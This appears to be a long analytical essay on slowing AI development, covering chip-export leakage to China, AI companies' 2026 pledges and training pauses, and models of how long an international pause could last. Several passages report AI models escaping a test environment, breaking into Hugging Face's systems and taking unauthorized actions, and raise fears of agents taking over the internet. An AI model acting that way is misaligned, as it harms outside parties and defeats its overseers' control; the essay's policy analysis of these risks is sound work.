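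The figure for Chinese-made chips may also include a good deal of leakage. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's newer model has two dies, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million. In principle, TSMC could have made the dies for all of them.

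Nobody has estimated how much computing power Chinese developers have saved by improving their methods in response to the controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives one indication. In November the Chinese developer Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, roughly three or four times as many. But size is a poor guide to training compute, and Z.AI might have wanted a smaller model even with unlimited chips.

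Another method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. It saves a lot of computation, but somebody else has to train the better model first. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder, and their safeguards are partly why Z.AI's next flagship model is late. If a pause stopped all the leading developers, distillation would still help the others catch up, but only to the level of the best existing model.

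### Why a third is not the leakage rate

Epoch AI gets its figure of a third by dividing the smuggled computing power by all the computing power located in China. Including the chips rented abroad lowers the smuggled share to about 22%. A leakage rate would instead divide the smuggled computing power by the computing power that the controls took away, which depends on how much China would have bought without them.

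Before the controls, Nvidia got 20 to 25% of its revenue from China, according to McGuire. Suppose China would have bought 20% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents without the controls, or 4 million. It legally bought 460,000, so the controls cut its legal purchases by about 3.5 million. Smuggling replaced 660,000 of those, a leakage rate of 19%. If China would have bought only 10%, or 2 million, the same amount of smuggling is a leakage rate of 43%.

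In the 20% case, counting all the rented chips raises the rate to 48%, and adding all the Chinese-made chips raises it to 73%. Both additions overstate the response to the controls, because Chinese companies would have rented some computing power abroad anyway, and Huawei was already designing AI chips before 2022. If 20% is a fair guess at what China would have bought, the rate is probably between 19% and 73%.

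### Where the withheld chips went

That calculation measures how much computing power China got back. The controls' effect on AI development worldwide also depends on what happened to the chips that Chinese companies did not get. Most seem to have gone to other buyers, because Nvidia has had more orders for its best chips than it can fill.

IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, which use the same memory. American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as Chinese customers gained. By the same arithmetic, blocking production of H200s for China would give other buyers 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China loses, a leakage rate of 170%. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot raise output, and it does not apply to the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in late 2025, since demand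 for them was weak outside China.

Rented chips may be starting to move in the same way. Asian data centers have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from its level at the end of October. Bankers in Malaysia said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centers had stalled even before the November rule came out (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Some of those data centers may never be built, but others will presumably buy the chips meant for them.

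The controls have therefore probably done more to change who has the world's AI computing power than to reduce the total. China's difficulties are evidence that restricting compute can slow the targeted country, but not that these controls have slowed AI development worldwide.

### Whether the controls slowed China

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world total, with a third of them outside China. A second ChinaTalk analyst got nearly the same number by working backward from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, but ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten. About three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to IFP.

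CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. One of its better arguments is that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. CNAS also found that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips. It took this as a sign of a strong incentive to smuggle, but the finding also shows how much Chinese developers still relied on chips that the United States could restrict.

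McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls are working. Even on generous assumptions, he expected Huawei to produce only 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. He also notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

These readings are compatible, because CNAS compares smuggled chips with China's supply and McGuire compares China's supply with America's. A country can smuggle in a third of its chips and still be very short of them. But McGuire's evidence partly reflects a different restriction. Huawei's output is low largely because the United States and its allies also limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. If Chinese factories could make advanced chips in large numbers, limits on buying Nvidia chips would matter much less.

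The most direct evidence of delay comes from anonymous sources familiar with the companies' plans. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

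These are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule may not achieve. The company could also find other chips or get more out of the ones it has. Still, doubling the interval would be a large effect for a rule that leaves Moonshot free to do the same research at home. Kimi K3 is a reason for caution about how much controls slow the company, because it came close to the best American models after almost four years of them, though Moonshot could still rent chips abroad at the time.

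### A restriction aimed at a rival

McGuire describes the goal of the controls as maximizing America's advantage in AI over China. This goal gives the Chinese government a strong reason to tolerate smuggling and to pay for a domestic chip industry. A mutual pause would weaken that motive, because China would no longer be falling behind an advancing United States. Beijing could also ban the trade in smuggled chips, which it now allows. Leakage might then be well below what the United States has seen since 2022.

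During a pause, companies would still want to sell better models, and a government might be more tempted to cheat if it thought its rival had really stopped. A pause would also have to cover the millions of chips that each country already has, which border controls cannot reach. Smugglers have mostly spread their chips among many buyers, but a government that broke a pause would probably want its chips in one place. The number of smuggled chips therefore matters less than how large a site a government could hide.

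A mutual pause should at least produce better records. Malaysia and China each publish their side of the server trade, and outsiders found the $3.2 billion gap only by comparing the two. Two governments that wanted a pause to hold could compare individual shipments. They could also require chips to report their location, which CNAS has proposed for American chips sold abroad.

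## What AI companies and governments have pledged and done about slowing down

The United States imposed its chip controls on Chinese developers. In 2026 the leading American developers also began to call for limits on themselves, though most of these are still proposals. The companies have taken a few steps, mainly short pauses in parts of their training, and outsiders know about these largely from the companies' own announcements.

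### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

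No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month. OpenAI came closest to complying, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But this is poor evidence that the letter changed anything, because Altman also criticized the letter, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 only the previous summer and may well not have been ready to start on a successor.

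Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the idea of a pause came too early in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time.

### How Anthropic loosened its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need before it developed or released models with certain dangerous capabilities. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, moved away from that promise.

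Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gave his reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not. But the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not keep similar ones.

The next levels of Anthropic's old policy seemed to require the company to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities that triggered this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something just as drastic.

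He opposed such a pause because he did not expect other developers to join it. He also doubted it would alarm governments into acting, because a company may be in what he calls a "grey zone", where it can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic had already been in this position. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections because it could not make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

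Karnofsky in effect predicts a high leakage rate, though he does not estimate one. The true rate would depend on how far ahead the pausing company was and whether its rivals could speed up. The rivals would quickly win some of its customers, but they might not have the chips to do much more research.

A company spokeswoman gave a more political explanation, telling *Time* that policymakers now put competitiveness and growth first, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The digest describes the new policy as essentially letting Anthropic release models it considers dangerous once competitors have released comparably risky ones. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. Both explanations may be true, but Anthropic still dropped the implied commitment before ever having to act on it, once doing so began to look burdensome. That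 is a bad sign for how well voluntary promises will last.

### What the July 2026 statement asks for

Five months later, employees of several leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nearly 1,400 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support international work on technical tools and governance methods to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. This work is meant to make it possible to slow down later. The statement doesn't ask anyone to postpone anything now, unlike Berg's 1974 letter, which asked scientists to postpone specific experiments.

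That made it easy to support, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Some signatories wanted more, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wrote that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

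### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer after their models misbehaved in tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own.

On August 18 OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI was also slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework, which it was rewriting at the time.

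Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But on September 1 it revealed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents. Most of that training had resumed by then. Anthropic had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

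Anthropic's two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first was about its models' growing capabilities and the second was about specific incidents. Still, nobody could have learned from the August statement that some training had stopped. The company had done more than outsiders knew, but it would have been just as hard for them to notice if it had done less. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

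### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei went further than the July statement and argued that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, which he attributed to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

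Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Giving evaluators access doesn't slow development, but it would let them check whether a company that claimed to be slowing down was doing so. Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

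Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on November 30 and proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The law would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This goes further than Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June proposed a government power to block deployment and left more aggressive measures for later. He still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

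Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of data. The company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

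Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair for Anthropic's position in the race, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The effect on AI development as a whole is probably much smaller, because rivals can keep training and Anthropic may have used the chips for other research in the meantime.

### OpenAI's position

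OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants industry-wide limits. In November he proposed perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

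Here p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. If that probability is always one in ten, the model's perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably set a minimum perplexity.

Such a limit could catch progress that a compute cap misses, because better methods lower perplexity even when compute stays the same. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The companies would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

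The table separates what the companies have done from what they have promised or proposed.

| Measure | Who | Status in early December 2026 | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some reinforcement learning, two weeks | OpenAI | Done in August | Training |
| Pause in riskier reinforcement learning, several weeks | Anthropic | Done; mostly over by September | Training |
| Pretraining delay, at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way | Training of one model |
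| Pause in general release of new advanced models | Anthropic | Under way | Public access |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Begun | Nothing directly |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic | Promised | Internal use |
| Industry-wide limits based on perplexity | Pachocki | Proposed | Development |
| Power to block training or deployment | Amodei | Proposed | Training and release |
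| International tools for pacing | July signatories | Requested | Nothing yet |

### Governments and antitrust law

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These measures do not require a slowdown, though audits and oversight could help verify one.

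International cooperation has not got much further. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praises these steps in a footnote. A hotline could be useful after an accident, but it would not limit what either country builds. Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls while seeking China's cooperation. In his first essay, he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Chinese officials could reasonably read that as a request that China stay behind.

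Antitrust law is another domestic obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. A court might treat a private deal to delay AI models as such an agreement, even if the motive was safety. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The legal risk is a good reason for companies not to make a secret pact, but any of them could still slow down alone or ask Congress to slow them all down. Antitrust law was less of a concern for Berg's colleagues in 1974 because they were not yet competing to sell anything.

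### Do the companies mean it?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sold the shares on November 19, raising $81 billion, and the second essay followed 11 days later.

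A limit that kept every company at its current position would benefit the leader, so the timing is somewhat suspicious. But Altman and Musk also responded favorably to the first essay, and by Karpf's account OpenAI was trailing. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why a company would delay its own next model while its rivals continued, unless it needed to do the security work anyway.

Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry and use that position to spread good safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this pushes its competitors to race as well, and that the safety standards it spreads are "still woefully inadequate" and don't justify the added racing. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, and he supports much of the proposed legislation.

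*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The six-week delay gives that some support, but it is only weak evidence that the company would wait a year if safety required it.

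### From public release to internal use

Governments have mostly tried to control the release of models. In an executive order, Trump asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On June 12, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign-born staff, and the company had to switch off both models for every customer, according to The Next Web. The ban severely restricted two finished models but did not prohibit training new ones.

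AI developers can use a model heavily long before they release it to the public. They train and test it, then use it for their own coding and research. They may also offer it to a few partners before general release. A company that halts only general release can continue all the earlier steps.

More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in tests. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones. A mathematician at Anthropic has used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another at OpenAI has helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so a model can harm people outside the company even when it is withheld from the public.

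Halting release could even speed up development, because chips that would have served the new model could be used for research instead. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research and training. If serving a new model would take another 10% of its chips, releasing it would leave 30% for research and training. Without the release, the company would keep the full 40%, a third more. Over a longer period, the lost revenue would tend to slow development, because the company would have less money to buy chips.

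There are still good reasons to hold back a dangerous model. Criminals cannot use it unless they steal it or otherwise get access. Rival developers cannot train their own models on its answers, so halting its release may slow the followers more than the leader. But outsiders cannot test it either, much as they lost sight of Total Information Awareness when parts of it moved to the NSA. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

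The 14-day wait is the only step on Anthropic's list aimed directly at internal use. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company would wait two weeks before using it for research on making future models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, its researchers would be without the newest one for about 15% of the time. They could keep using the previous model during the wait, so research would slow down by less than that.

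## Models of how long an AI pause would hold

The leading AI companies have so far paused parts of their training for weeks at a time. Nobody has tried a multi-year worldwide pause, so estimates of how long one could last come from models. The mathematics is mostly simple, but choosing the numbers is harder, and the modelers had little evidence for several of the most important ones.

### How a compute cap wears out

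Better methods eventually bring a dangerous capability under a fixed compute cap, and a formula shows when. If the capability now takes R times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, it comes within reach after t years, when aᵗ equals R. Taking logarithms gives:

years until the cap fails = ln(R) ÷ ln(a)

Barnett cites published estimates of *a* that range from 3 to 60. For a capability that takes 100 times the capped compute, ln(R) is about 4.6. If *a* is 3, the cap lasts 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 years. If *a* is 60, it lasts 4.6 ÷ 4.1, or about 1.1 years.

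Making the cap ten times lower raises R to 1,000 but adds only about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one.

A cap might also slow the improvement in methods, a possibility that Epoch AI's evidence supports but these figures leave out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and predicts that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of task length. That could only happen if methods improved more slowly too. To test the model, the researchers compared larger and smaller versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose with training compute at about the same rate in both. This is good evidence that task length depends on training compute, but not that researchers with less compute would find fewer improvements in methods.

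### A draft treaty that also limits research

Barnett thinks that any halt of more than a few months would probably need limits on research too. The most detailed plan with such limits is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would

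- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- allow more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place only at monitored sites (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025)
- ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not legally repeat the training of many of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest runs have since used at least 25 times as much. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. Progress in methods would take more than six years to make up that difference at the slow rate, but less than two at the fast one.

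The limit of 16 chips fits the training cap because, if each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second, 16 of them need about four years to perform 10^24. But if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, after three years a single chip could do the work of 16 today, and inspectors would have to look for individual chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could undermine the treaty with little warning.

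Research is harder to police than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes a study of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would have plenty of ideas but struggle to find out which ones work at large scale.

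Researchers may be easier to track, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher lists 28 ways to check on them and their work, including interviews, automated code reviews, and rewards for whistleblowers. Some of these methods have a weak record. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site, which the host state can't refuse, but no state has ever requested one.

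Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the cap that lasts 4.2 years at the slow rate would last 42 years. But research usually has diminishing returns, so progress would probably slow by less. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, the cap would last about 13 years at the slow rate and 3.5 years at the fast rate.

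Those figures assume that people do the research. If AI systems come to do most of it, a government could cheat with only chips and a copy of a good model. Scher notes that inspectors would have an advantage because few people would object to constant surveillance of an AI system. But this helps only at sites they know about.

### Whether inspectors could find the chips

Inspectors may not know about every site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well outsiders could detect data centers of different sizes. Sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but the chance of detection falls sharply for smaller sites. A state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though this would be difficult near the top of that range.

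The first figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The range for concealed sites is even more uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs more research. But a treaty that relied on finding hidden sites could work only if that range were wrong by a very large factor. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's training cap in a little over two days and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight months.

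A treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on keeping chips from reaching hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, because so few factories make them, but it is too late to do this for existing chips. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. Estimates of smuggling into China make that number plausible. Those chips are probably spread over many places, but nobody can currently prove it.

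### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

Even good detection helps only if it comes early enough for the other country to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how early that is. The paper models two countries, a leader and a follower, approaching AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader has developed. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets close. If the leader stops, the follower takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In the simplest version of the model:

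catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. If d is 0.132 and u is 3.9, catching up takes 1.59 ÷ 0.132, or about 12 months, even though the follower starts six months behind.

The 12 months is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, and chose the other numbers to fit them. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, these choices imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share that nobody has measured.

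Next, Gan supposes that both countries agree to a 36-month pause. They stop making AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so it catches up faster. It would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year, and 5.74 months if it started after two. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to notice the cheating and restart its own program before the follower draws level.

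The last part of the model is a game about whether the countries would keep the agreement. Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If monitors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. When the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

Cheating and cooperating have the same expected payoff, 2.5, when monitoring has about a 32% chance of exposing cheating within the response window. Monitoring deters cheating if the chance is at least that high. A shorter window requires faster monitoring, which costs more.

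Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 pays for enough monitoring as long as the window is at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to this length at month 18.9, and after that the countries would be better off without the agreement. By month 24, enough monitoring would cost 1.8. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8.

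The agreement could fail even before month 18.9. Racing, like pausing, is a stable outcome of the game from the first day, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too. A country that cheated would also have only a 32% chance of being exposed, and so a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is about three and a half times what the countries would be willing to pay for.

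### How much the dates depend on guesses

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and tests many alternatives. The table shows how long cooperation could last under some of them.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation could hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
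| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| The leader's share of control after a race is 55% instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to answer a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Catastrophe risks match Gan's own scenario | 10.4, and not before month 6.1 |

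The figure of 31.8 is partly an artifact of the pause's 36-month length. By then, too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies.

The bottom row is the most serious problem for the model. Gan's game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe from a race and 10% from a pause, but the simulated figures in the same paper are 80% and 2.3%. With the simulated figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first do nothing, because rejoining the race would be too dangerous. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Cooperation is therefore possible for only about four months in the middle of the pause.

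The dates also depend on what counts as winning. Gan treats the pause as broken once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But in the same simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. If winning means reaching that level first, the follower gains little by cheating, and the agreement could last much longer.

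Recent evidence suggests that the lag between countries is shorter than Gan assumes, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the scores of the best proprietary ones. In early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, about half of Gan's six months. In the simple formula, halving the gap cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, not much more than the 6.89 months the agreement needs. If the gap is small because the follower's own research is strong, catching up could take less than four months. However, Raschka's comparison leaves out the American companies' unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

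A pause also has to be acceptable to the country in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently behind, but the pause in Gan's model leaves the gap unchanged. Gan's results suggest that cooperation could last until month 25.7 if the follower expected 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, because it would then gain more from an agreement and less from breaking it.

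### Losses that governments could not undo

Gan calculates how long an agreement could last once it exists, while Barnett examines whether governments could still impose one later. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments could lose control over AI development and grades each by how easily they could reverse it.

| Reversal | What happens |
|---|---|
| Possible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; no one is willing to enforce the rules |
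| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; more factories learn to make them; developers learn to train models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes agreement harder |
| Almost impossible | Methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less compute; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases it; AI that can run without people gets loose |

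Most of the political losses are reversible. A government that refuses inspections can later allow them, and Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Most of the technical losses are permanent, because researchers can't be made to forget a better method.

Trained models pose a similar problem. The largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and companies make many copies during training. A company that deleted a model would have no way to prove it. Training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, so after someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites.

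Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help develop a harmful successor. AI companies already use their models for research, so they may have built such a model already, or may build one soon.

The grades are Barnett's judgments, and the paper gives no probabilities. It is also slightly inconsistent about chips. The table rates losing the ability to track them as difficult to reverse, but the text says their widespread distribution might be "effectively irreversible".

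Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable advice for measures that sacrifice little, such as recording who owns AI chips and keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places. It is less helpful for deciding when to begin a halt that sacrifices a lot, because the same argument would apply in any year.

### Moving compute away from research

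Companies could also slow down without stopping, by spending less of their compute on making models more capable, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* for the AI Futures Project. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest then goes to safety work. Unlike a halt to public releases, this would not free up chips for research, and the company could earn more from its customers.

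Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI, by a year. That delay is believable. If the speed of research depends on the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would roughly halve it, and a year's progress would take about two years. But the 64% comes from an invented example, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they think the situation is urgent. They also call the delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

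The cap would require companies to log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for outside auditors to verify. Some jobs would be hard to classify, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The auditors would also have to confirm that a company had no unlogged chips and was not using a rival's public model to do its research.

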